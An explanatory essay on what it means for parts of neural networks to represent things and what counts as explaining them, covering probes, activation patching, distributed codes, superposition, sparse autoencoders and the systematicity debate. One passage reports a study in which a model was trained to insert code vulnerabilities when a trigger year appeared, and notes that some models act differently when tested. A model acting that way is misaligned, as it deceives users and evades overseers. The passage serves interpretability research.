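# What it means for part of a neural network to represent something, and what counts as explaining how the network works

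## A small neural network and two questions about it

An artificial neural network is made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules. Training produces a long list of numbers that let the network do its task, but no one decides what each number is for. Researchers who look inside trained networks make two kinds of claim. One is that an internal part represents something, for instance that a unit represents a curve in a picture, or that a pattern of activity represents the truth of a sentence. The other is that a certain set of parts explains what the network does. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about both kinds of claim, because neither "represents" nor "explains" has a settled meaning.

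Most research of this kind is now called mechanistic interpretability. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), it aims to find the mechanisms by which trained networks produce their outputs. These networks can have billions of adjustable numbers, but a network of thirteen units is enough to illustrate the disagreements.

### A network that compares two pairs

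The task is to decide whether the items in one pair are related in the same way as the items in another. A, A, B, B gets the answer "yes" because the items match in both pairs. A, B, C, D also gets "yes" because the items differ in both pairs. A, B, C, C gets "no" because the items match only in the second pair. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983, and others have since used it to test abstract thinking in infants and animals. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons have not.

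Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that performs the task with weights they chose by hand. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection between units has a weight, which may be negative. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Activity flows in one direction, from four input units, through two middle layers of four units each, called hidden units, to one output unit.

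Let the numbers x1 to x4 stand for the four items, so that identical items get identical numbers. Write a for the distance |x1 − x2| and b for the distance |x3 − x4|. The units of the first hidden layer, h1 to h4, compute:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 can be above zero, and their sum is a. In the same way h3 and h4 add up to b. The second hidden layer, k1 to k4, adds and subtracts these sums:

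k1 = ReLU(a − b), k2 = ReLU(b − a), k3 = a, k4 = b

The output unit then computes:

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4) = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means "same relation", and anything above zero means "different relations". The published weight matrix shows the last two weights as 0.99 with no minus sign, which must be a mistake. With positive weights, the output would be above zero whenever either pair failed to match, and the network would give the wrong answer for A, B, C, D. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the longer paper the example comes from, subtracts both terms in its output formula.

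Here are two inputs worked through by hand.

| Input | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | Sum at the output unit | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 6 | 2, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 2 − 1.98 − 3.96 = −3.94 | 0 | same relation |
| 3, 3, 2, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 4 − 0 − 3.96 = 0.04 | 0.04 | different relations |

When exactly one pair matches, one distance is zero, and the output is one hundredth of the other distance. With a weight of −1 instead of −0.99, the output would be zero. When neither pair matches, the subtraction normally outweighs |a − b| and the output is zero. The output is positive only if one distance is more than 199 times the other. For example, the input 201, 1, 3, 2 has distances of 200 and 1, and the network wrongly answers "different relations". This error cannot happen if every input is 0 or 1, as in the algorithm with which Geiger and colleagues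 compare the network.

Which part of the network registers that the first two items match? In the first hidden layer, it takes two units, h1 and h2. A zero in h1 means that the first item's number is no larger than the second's, and a zero in h2 means that the second's is no larger than the first's, so both are zero exactly when the two items match. A zero in h1 alone doesn't show a match, because h1 is zero for the pair 1, 3 as well as for 3, 3.

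We can treat the activations of h1 and h2 as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The pair 3, 1 gives the point (2, 0), and the pair 1, 3 gives (0, 2). Every mismatched pair gives a point on one of the two axes, and every matching pair gives (0, 0), where the axes meet. This space of possible activity patterns, with one dimension for each unit, is called an activation space. We can't draw the activation space of a layer with several thousand units, because it has several thousand dimensions, but distances and directions in it still make sense.

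### Training, probes and interventions

Real networks get their weights from training, which starts with random values. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from the output to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

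*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) used a three-layer ReLU network that had learned the pair task in this way. Its weights lack the tidy pattern of the hand-built ones. According to *Causal Abstraction*, inspecting the weights of such a network gives no insight into whether it compares the pairs one at a time, as the hand-built version does.

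A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. On the hand-built network, a simple probe could add h1 and h2 and report "match" if the total is zero. Another could report whether the first item's number is larger than the second's by checking whether h1 is above zero. Neither would ever be wrong. But the order of the two items doesn't affect the network's answer, because swapping them swaps the values of h1 and h2 and leaves a, and therefore the output, unchanged. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between what someone can decode from the activity, which a probe reveals, and causal claims, which need an intervention.

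Intervening means overriding part of the network while it runs and observing the effect on the output. An interchange intervention (many researchers call it activation patching) replaces an internal state with the value it takes on another input. Suppose the network is processing 1, 3, 2, 6, where neither pair matches and the answer is "same relation", and we copy in values from a run on 3, 3, 2, 6, where the first pair matches. Copying h1 alone changes nothing, because h1 is zero in both runs. Copying h1 and h2 together sets a to zero, and the output becomes 0.04, "different relations", which is correct for an input whose first pair matches and whose second does not. The swap works reliably only when both units are copied together.

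### Vehicle and content

A natural summary is that h1 and h2 jointly represent whether the first pair matches. The two units are inside the network, while the match is a relation between two items in the input. Philosophers call the internal state or component that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the territory is the content.

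Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, traces the confusion through two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of a picture. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for contents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but later described features as directions in activation space. Researchers still don't use the word consistently, although Barez and colleagues define a feature as a vehicle, a geometric structure in activation space.

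The distinction between content and vehicle matters because a claim can be right about one and wrong about the other. Someone who said that h1 represents the match between the first two items would be right about the content but wrong about the vehicle. The reverse mistake is at least as easy to make with an image classifier, where a researcher may have found the right units and still not know whether they represent dogs or just fluffy things. Finding what a network represents and finding where it does so are separate tasks that may need different methods.

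Machine-learning researchers also often use "representation" loosely, for any internal activity pattern, whether or not it carries content. Williams and colleagues reserve the word for internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system. Whether a network contains representations is open to dispute only in this narrower sense.

### What makes a state represent something?

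We know every weight in the hand-built network, but the question still has no obvious answer. Take the state in which h1 is 2 and h2 is 0. It carries the information that the first two items differ, that their numbers differ by 2, and that the first number is larger. The later layers use the size of the difference and discard the order, while a correct answer requires only the information that the items differ. So the content we assign to the state depends on whether we look at what it correlates with, what the rest of the network does with it, or what the task requires.

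Identifying the vehicle is no easier. In the second hidden layer, unit k3 always equals a, so it is zero exactly when the first pair matches, and a probe on this unit alone would score perfectly. If we run 3, 1, 2, 6 again and force k3 from 2 down to 0, as if the first pair had matched, the sum at the output unit rises to 2 − 3.96 = −1.96. This is still negative, so the answer stays at "same relation". If k3 were the network's record of a match, the answer should have changed to "different relations". It doesn't change because k2 still holds a value that depends on the old distance. So k3 tracks the match perfectly, but setting it to zero does not have the effect that a real match would have. Whether k3 represents the match depends on how much weight one gives to what the unit tracks, relative to how the network uses it.

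The network gives the wrong answer to 201, 1, 3, 2. Its first hidden layer registers both mismatches correctly, but the output weights cause an error. This could be described as the network representing the input accurately up to that point and then using that representation incorrectly. It could also be described as a distance of 1 being too small, for this network, to count as a mismatch next to a distance of 200. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions. Many philosophers hold that a state cannot represent anything unless it can also misrepresent, so a theory of representation has to distinguish between the two.

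### What must an explanation of the network contain?

A full list of the network's weights is enough to predict every output, including the mistakes. Few people would accept the list as an explanation, even for a network of thirteen units, and for a network with billions of weights it would be useless to a human reader. Geiger and colleagues instead offer a three-step algorithm: check whether the first two items match, check whether the last two match, then check whether the two results agree. They argue that the algorithm explains the network because interventions on one have matching effects in the other, a relation they call causal abstraction.

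The algorithm is much easier to understand than the weights, and it would apply equally to a second network that performed the same steps with different weights. But it omits the distances and 0.99, so it doesn't explain why the network gets 201, 1, 3, 2 wrong. Someone repairing the network would need to know its parts and how they connect. Explaining why the network has these weights would require another kind of answer. In this case, its designers wanted a small positive remainder when one pair matches. For a trained network, the answer would involve the examples and the error that training reduced. It is an open question whether these are rival explanations, of which at most one is correct, or answers to different questions.

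### From connectionism to large models

Connectionism is the research programme that models the mind with networks of simple connected units instead of programs that manipulate symbols. It began in the 1940s and stalled after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network without hidden units cannot compute "one or the other but not both". (Checking whether two items match is the negation of that function, so the pair network needs its hidden layers.) In 1986 backpropagation gave researchers a practical way to train hidden units, which raised both questions. A modeller who sets the weights by hand can decide beforehand what each unit stands for, but what the units of a trained network stand for has to be discovered. Working out how trained networks did their tasks became, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, "a major undertaking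 unto itself". In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern across all the hidden units rather than a unit of their own. Connectionists also offered their networks as theories of human thought, in competition with symbolic ones, so they had to defend the view that those patterns represented something and that a network which reproduced a human skill helped to explain it.

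Today's large models raise the same questions with more at stake, because people want to rely on what researchers find inside them. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them in different ways, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but simple probes on the model's internal activity could still detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The probes might equally have found the model's representation of deceiving someone, its representation of the year, or some by-product of either that the model never uses. Even a correct interpretation of what the probes detected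 would not explain how the model comes to write insecure code. Williams and colleagues see a similar gap in attempts to catch models lying by comparing their outputs with their internal "beliefs", because a probe's success at predicting whether a sentence is true does not establish that the model believes it.

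## Representation spread over many units

A probe can draw on one unit or on thousands, so a successful probe doesn't show which part of the network is the vehicle. Connectionists in the 1980s held that the vehicle is usually a pattern of activity across many units, and that a single unit in the pattern need not mean anything on its own. Most current methods for interpreting large models rely on some version of this idea.

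### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compare two ways of coding a set of items. A local code gives each item its own unit. A distributed code represents each item as a pattern over many units, and each unit belongs to the patterns of many items.

With ten units that can each be on or off, a local code can represent ten items. A distributed code can represent 120 if it switches on exactly three units per item, and 1,024 if it allows every combination. But a local code can show two items at once by switching on two units, while two distributed patterns may be hard to tell apart when combined. In the three-unit code, if units 1 to 5 are all on, the items could be {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, or {1, 2, 4} and {3, 4, 5}.

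Their main argument concerns learning. Someone who hears that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a toy version with six units, the chimpanzee is the pattern {1, 2, 3}, the gorilla {1, 2, 4}, the gibbon {1, 2, 5} and the orangutan {1, 2, 6}, so all the apes share units 1 and 2. A separate "likes onions" unit adds up the weights from the active units, and all the weights start at zero. The network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adding a third to each of the weights from units 1, 2 and 3, which raises the chimpanzee's total to 1. This also raises the gorilla's total to two thirds, even though the network has had no training on gorillas, whereas with a local code it would still be zero.

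Suppose the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, and is trained on all three facts until its outputs are correct. The gorilla's total falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. Most of the chimpanzee's total now comes from unit 3, which no other ape uses, so the weights encode the taste for onions mainly as a peculiarity of chimpanzees. Transfer between animals helps only if similar animals have similar patterns. When items share units but have nothing else in common, transfer is harmful, which Hinton and colleagues call interference.

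Distributed codes can also be more precise. Suppose that units have to represent the position of a dot, and that each unit is active when the dot is inside its own circular zone. Larger zones give a more accurate position, because the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses a zone's boundary, and a dot moving along a line crosses more boundaries when the zones are large. In a space of k dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so k = 6 and doubling the radius makes the code 2^5 = 32 times as accurate. This scheme, called coarse coding, suits things that seldom occur close together, because when several dots fall inside the same zones, the pattern no longer shows which positions produced it.

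Hinton and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a network learned to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings, with 99.9% accuracy. It used a middle layer of 20 units, each of which helped to code many words. Removing one of these units typically made the network slightly worse at several words, whereas with a local code it would have lost one word altogether. The researchers also added noise to every connection of the middle layer, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few words left out. Retraining substantially improved performance on the omitted words as well. The word–meaning pairs were random, so practising some could not teach the network anything about the others. The omitted words improved because the same weights stored all the words.

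### Smolensky's subsymbols

Hinton and colleagues offered distributed codes as a way to implement symbolic schemes in parallel hardware, and explicitly not as a rival to them. Paul Smolensky went further in 1988. In passages quoted in Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, he defines "subsymbols" as the activities of individual units. Where a symbolic program would use one symbol, a network typically uses many subsymbols, and one step of the program, such as fetching an item from memory, becomes many small numerical operations. Concepts appear only at a higher level of description, where the subsymbols merge into something like symbols.

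In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) write that when a representation is spread over many units, a single unit's activity signals a "microfeature" that makes no sense in isolation, because its interpretation depends on which other microfeatures are present.

Distributed representation is attractive because its patterns, unlike written words, can reflect similarities between the things they represent. In a good distributed code, the gorilla's pattern resembles the chimpanzee's, whereas the word "gorilla" looks no more like "chimpanzee" than like "gondola". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Andy Clark's 1993 work, concludes that the internal properties of such a pattern carry information about what it represents. It adds that connectionists can therefore avoid the old puzzle of what gives the basic symbols of a mental language their meaning,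 because they have no basic symbols. That conclusion seems too quick, because similarities between patterns may show which contents are alike, but another set of things could be alike in the same ways. Critics raised a different objection, that thoughts need parts that can recombine, and Smolensky answered it with a construction based on tensor products.

Smolensky claims that concepts are spread over many units and that the individual units have no meaning of their own. The first claim can be true without the second. In the onion example, every animal is a pattern of three units, yet unit 1 stands for being an ape.

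### Looking inside NETtalk

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's NETtalk, a network for pronouncing English, gave an early chance to test both claims. It takes in seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). It has 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units and 26 output units, most of which code properties of speech sounds such as voicing. Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a version that had learned the 1,000 most common English words to 95% accuracy.

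For any input, about 20% of the hidden units were highly active and most of the others were nearly inactive. This puts the code between a local one and one in which every unit takes part. A few units had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then looked at the whole layer. The training words contained 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound it has in "cat". For each pairing, they calculated the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional activation space. A clustering program joined the closest points into groups, then joined the closest groups, until it had built a tree. The deepest split separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Vowel pairings with the same letter grouped together, while consonant pairings grouped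 more by similarity of sound.

A clustering program will build a tree from any numbers, so one tree proves little. Sejnowski and Rosenberg got better evidence by repeating the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The networks' final weights were completely different, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units in different networks that did the same job, but the trees agreed except in some details. The similarity between the networks was therefore not at the level of single units. The trees do not show that the output units used the groupings, because nobody intervened on the groupings.

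### Single units that seemed to make sense

In 1995 István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues studied a network that fitted Smolensky's picture less well. It had 14 input, 10 hidden and 3 output units, and they trained it on 576 short logical arguments to classify each one by type and as valid or invalid. Its units were "value units", whose activity peaks when the summed input is near one particular value and falls off on either side. The researchers ran all 576 arguments through the trained network and plotted the activity of each hidden unit, with one dot per argument. The dots fell into separate bands, and the researchers looked for input properties shared by all the arguments in each band.

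Hidden unit 8's activity fell into three bands, each containing 192 arguments. Its average activity was 0.03 when the first premise contained "or", 0.11 when it contained "if … then" and 0.82 when it contained "not both … and". Every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units. The properties behind that combination matched the textbook rule except for one condition, which the network did not need because no training example depended on it. Berkeley concludes that subsymbols can stand for things much as symbols do, and that connectionist networks may turn out to be symbolic systems.

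Berkeley acknowledges that Unit 8 was unusually tidy. The bands of other units often had complicated sets of properties, and a band near zero activity often had none. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, trained a similar network to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones. Their description of a single band lists more than a dozen properties, some of them conditional on others. It is debatable whether such a list interprets the band or merely records which mushrooms fell into it. Dawson and Medler also report that the 1995 study did not find banding to be typical of standard units, so the neat bands result partly from the choice of value units.

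Piercey and Dawson replied to Berkeley with a network that answered 312 questions about six family trees of identical shape. Two of its six hidden units registered which family the question was about. The other four had to identify a person, but their bands corresponded to groups of questions. For the question "Who is Victoria's father?", one unit falls in a band that also covers the question about her mother, and another falls in a band that covers every question with a male answer. The network identifies the father by combining the bands, which is coarse coding again. Dawson had also worked on the 1995 study, so its own team disagreed about what the bands showed. The bands are evidence against the claim that single units never make sense, but they do little to weaken the claim that concepts spread over many units.

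### Units, directions and regions

When a single unit doesn't carry a representation, something else in activation space must. The candidates are easiest to compare in the first hidden layer of the hand-built pair network, where h1 and h2 respond to the first two items.

The simplest candidate for the part of a network that represents something is a single unit. Early work on image classifiers often studied one unit at a time, in line with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers found that many units, in both artificial networks and brains, respond to several apparently unrelated things. It calls such units polysemantic. Representing something may also take more than one unit, as in the pair network, where both h1 and h2 are needed to show a match.

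A direction in activation space gives each unit a weight. Reading the direction means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. In the pair network, the direction with weights (1, 1) gives h1 + h2, the distance between the two items, and the direction (1, −1) gives h1 − h2, which shows which item is larger and by how much. Both units therefore help carry both quantities, but the later layers use only the distance.

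The vehicles could also be regions of activation space. In 2007 the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed that in some networks they are clusters of points in the activation space of a hidden layer. He argued that clusters explain how a network classifies new examples correctly, since a new example produces activity close to that of familiar ones. The bands of unit 8 are clusters in a one-dimensional space. In the pair network, clustering would probably split the mismatched pairs into two groups, one along each axis, although the rest of the network treats both groups alike.

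Feraz Azhar proposed in 2016 that the vehicles are polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. A unit with a threshold divides the activation space of the layer before it along a flat boundary, and several such units cut the space into polytopes. A polytope's borders depend on what later units do, unlike those of a cluster, which depend on where activity falls. In the pair network, if the second distance stays at 4, the final answer is "different relations" whenever h1 + h2 is below about 0.02. These points form a small triangle at the corner where the axes meet, and the network treats any point inside it as a match, including points from pairs that don't quite match.

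Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that one network can contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, so there may be no need to choose between them. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, Mallory finds content both in directions and in the distances between activations. The distances can carry content because the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, compute how activations relate to one another. An older recurrent network, which compresses a whole text into one list of numbers, has no operation that compares activations in this way. In some schemes for assigning codes to pieces of text, the relations between the codes don't correspond to anything in the world. On this view, identifying a network's vehicles requires checking which operations it performs.

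### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Most interpretability research since about 2022 has bet on directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode contents as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. (A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin.) If φ is the direction for some content, then reading φ shows how strongly the content is present, and adding more of φ to the activity should make the model behave as if the content were more strongly present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which directions are the best description of all contents, from a weaker one that covers only some. On the strong version, the activity h for any input is approximately a weighted sum:

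h ≈ α1φ1 + α2φ2 + α3φ3 + …

Each α is the strength of one content. The formula doesn't require a direction to match a single unit. The units' axes matter to the computation where a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. But a transformer also has a residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to, and no axis is special in that stream. One could rotate its axes, adjust the weights to compensate and get the same outputs.

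A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a language model seems to need to represent far more things than that. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, is that models use more directions than they have dimensions, so some of the directions partly overlap.

For example, three directions in a plane can be placed 120 degrees apart: φ1 = (1, 0), φ2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and φ3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Reading one direction while another is active at strength 1 gives −0.5 instead of 0, and this error is the interference.

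| Contents present | Activity of the two units | Reading of φ1 | Reading of φ2 | Reading of φ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one content is present, a ReLU in the next layer can remove the interference by turning both negative readings into zero. When two are present, each registers at half strength. When all three are present, the activity is the same as when none is. The scheme is therefore useful only when contents rarely coincide. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in half of all inputs. The two units are also polysemantic, since the first responds to all three contents and the second to two of them.

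Directions tend to overlap much less in larger spaces. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here, so a very large number of directions can be nearly independent. The small overlaps still add up, and with ten other contents present at full strength, the typical interference is about 0.1.

Coarse coding also required that the things it codes seldom occur close together, but it differs from superposition in why units are shared. In the onion example, chimpanzees and gorillas share units because they are alike, and this sharing makes the network generalise. In superposition, unrelated contents share units because there are too few units to give each its own. The overlap is then what Hinton and colleagues called interference, a drawback of fitting more contents into the network.

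### Sparse autoencoders

If activity is a sum of overlapping directions, researchers need a way to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity patterns of the first. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study. For an activity pattern h, each hidden unit i computes a strength

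f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i)

where e_i is a list of learned weights, e_i · h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b_i is a learned constant. Each hidden unit also has a learned direction d_i. The output is an attempt to rebuild h as the sum of all the f_i d_i, usually plus a constant. In the basic version, training reduces

|h − rebuilt h|² + λ × (sum of all f_i)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises total activity, so that only a few hidden units are active for any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers do not specify in advance what the hidden units should represent. After training, they examine the inputs that activate a hidden unit most strongly and suggest a name for its direction.

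In the example with three directions, an autoencoder whose hidden units have φ1, φ2 and φ3 as both weights and directions would rebuild any single content perfectly with one active unit. If contents 1 and 2 often occur together, the autoencoder must also often rebuild their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Rebuilding it from φ1 and φ2 at full strength takes a total activity of 2, but a fourth hidden unit in its direction needs an activity of only 1. The penalty therefore favours a unit for the combination, even though the underlying network has no separate direction for it. More generally, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that finding a set of directions that rebuilds the activity sparsely does not establish that those directions correspond to a unique set of concepts. Different training runs can also produce different sets of directions.

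Researchers who use sparse autoencoders continue the connectionist programme by looking for vehicles of representation in patterns across a whole layer, as in the cluster analysis of NETtalk. Unlike Smolensky, they hope to split each pattern into parts that a person can name, with one hidden unit of the autoencoder for each part. This amounts to translating a distributed code into a local one, which is closer to Berkeley's reading of the banded units.

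The linear hypothesis remains in use because several results support its weaker version. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of distinct directions from language models. Many are much easier to interpret than single units, and changing some of them alters what the model does. Simple probes that read one direction can detect a wide range of contents, and adding one direction can steer behaviour. Researchers have also found substantial evidence of nonlinear codes, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. Even a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

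The evidence for superposition is weaker than its popularity suggests. The hypothesis predicts polysemantic units, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that these can arise even in a network with enough units to give each content its own. The interpretable directions found by sparse autoencoders don't establish superposition either, because methods of this type can find such directions where there is none. Some researchers now try to prevent superposition, for example by training models in which most weights or activations are zero. Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that single units can be fairly interpretable in the wide hidden layers inside transformers, which typically have far more units than the residual stream has dimensions.

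## The objection that representations must have constituents

A plain sum of directions cannot show who did what to whom. If a network's activity for "John loves Mary" is the direction for John plus the direction for loving plus the direction for Mary, then "Mary loves John" produces the same activity, because order makes no difference to a sum. A written sentence avoids this problem because the position of each word shows its role. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thoughts must also have parts arranged in a structure. On their view, a network can model thinking only if it has this structure, and it is then just another way of building a symbolic computer.

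### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with the connectionists that minds contain states that represent the world, and that networks can be wired to work as symbolic computers. They disagreed about the kind of representation that thinking uses. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended a theory they called Classical, in which complex representations consist of simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Mental processes, according to the theory, respond to this structure. For example, a single process could turn any expression of the form "P and Q" into P, however complicated P and Q were.

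They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has "A and B" on a tape, and this expression literally contains the "A" that the machine writes next. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B", whose activity excites another node labelled "A". Although its label has parts, the first node has none, and the machine would run the same way with different labels. They argued that replacing each node with a pattern over many units would not help, because the units need not stand for parts of what the pattern represents.

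Their main argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Having either thought means being in a state that represents it.
3. The best explanation of the link between the two abilities is that both representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
4. A network whose representations lack such parts leaves the link unexplained.
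5. A network whose representations have such parts, and whose processes respond to them, implements a symbol system and is no rival to the Classical theory.

The property in step 1 is systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others of related structure. (Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example uses John and "the girl".) They contrast a real speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book, who might know how to say one sentence but not how to say it with the names swapped. They also bet, without citing an experiment, that animals are systematic, so an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

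Productivity is the ability to think, in principle, an unlimited number of different thoughts. A finite stock of parts with rules for combining them would explain it. But each person thinks only finitely many thoughts, and the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people can barely follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory, but they rested their case on systematicity, which does not require assuming that anyone's abilities are unlimited.

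Not everyone accepts step 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that careful definitions of systematicity make the claim either trivial or false. Brian McLaughlin defended the claim in *Systematicity redux* (2009). Most of the dispute, however, has been about steps 3 to 5.

A network could tell the two sentences apart by having separate features for John-as-lover and John-as-beloved, much as Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1987. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing would connect the two features. John-as-lover would be no more related to John-as-beloved than to "has a handle", so a network could easily have one without the other. A better reply would have to show how a network could build both features from a single representation of John.

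### Smolensky's tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) offers a method that does this. It splits a structure into roles, such as lover and beloved, and fillers, such as John and Mary. Each role and filler has its own vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written ⊗, which for two vectors is the outer product of matrix algebra. The sum of these products represents the whole structure.

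Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1). Let the lover role be (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), and the beloved role (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71). For "John loves Mary", the two bindings are:

John ⊗ lover = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)

Mary ⊗ beloved = (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71)

Adding them gives the activity of four units. We can find the lover by arranging the four numbers in two rows of two, multiplying each row by the lover role, and adding up the products in each row.

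| Sentence | First row | Second row | Result of multiplying by the lover role |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 | (1, 0), which is John |
| Mary loves John | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | (0, 1), which is Mary |

In the first sentence, the first row gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This works because multiplying the lover role by itself gives 1 and multiplying it by the beloved role gives 0, so everything bound to the beloved role drops out. The same four vectors can also be used to form "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". The verb is implicit in the roles, but it could have its own role.

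The roles need not be perpendicular. With (1, 0) for the lover and (0.6, 0.8) for the beloved, multiplying "John loves Mary" by the lover role gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives (1, 0), which is John alone. A correction like this exists as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. Once there are more roles than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and accuracy falls gradually as the structure grows.

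A bound structure can itself become a filler, as in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary". But the vectors grow quickly. If each filler and role has ten numbers, one binding takes 100 units, and binding the result to another role takes 1,000. Smolensky wanted networks to work on the whole pattern at once, by satisfying many weak constraints in parallel, and the symbolic description would be only approximately true of them. A network that instead took these structures apart and applied rules to them one step at a time might be faster than ordinary symbolic AI and survive more damage, but it would be just as brittle.

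### Are the constituents really there?

In their 1990 reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin stipulated that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other occurs. For example, writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John". They argued that the supposed constituents of a tensor product do not occur at all, so they cannot cause anything.

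The parts are easy to see in the example above because John and Mary each have two units to themselves. Suppose instead that John is (0.71, 0.71) and Mary is (0.71, −0.71), with the original roles. John-as-lover is then (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), Mary-as-beloved is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and their sum is (1, 0, 0, 1). Two of the four units are at zero, and neither pattern is visible in the sum. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) gives the same result, so the activity alone doesn't determine what its parts are.

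It is harder to show that the parts make no causal difference. A later unit with a weight of 0.5 from each of the four units takes the value 1 for "John loves Mary" and 0 for "Mary loves John", whose pattern is (1, 0, 0, −1), and this difference can affect the rest of the network. The later unit therefore responds to who the lover is, which is the kind of sensitivity that step 5 describes, even if a critic insists that the cause is the whole pattern and not John's part in it.

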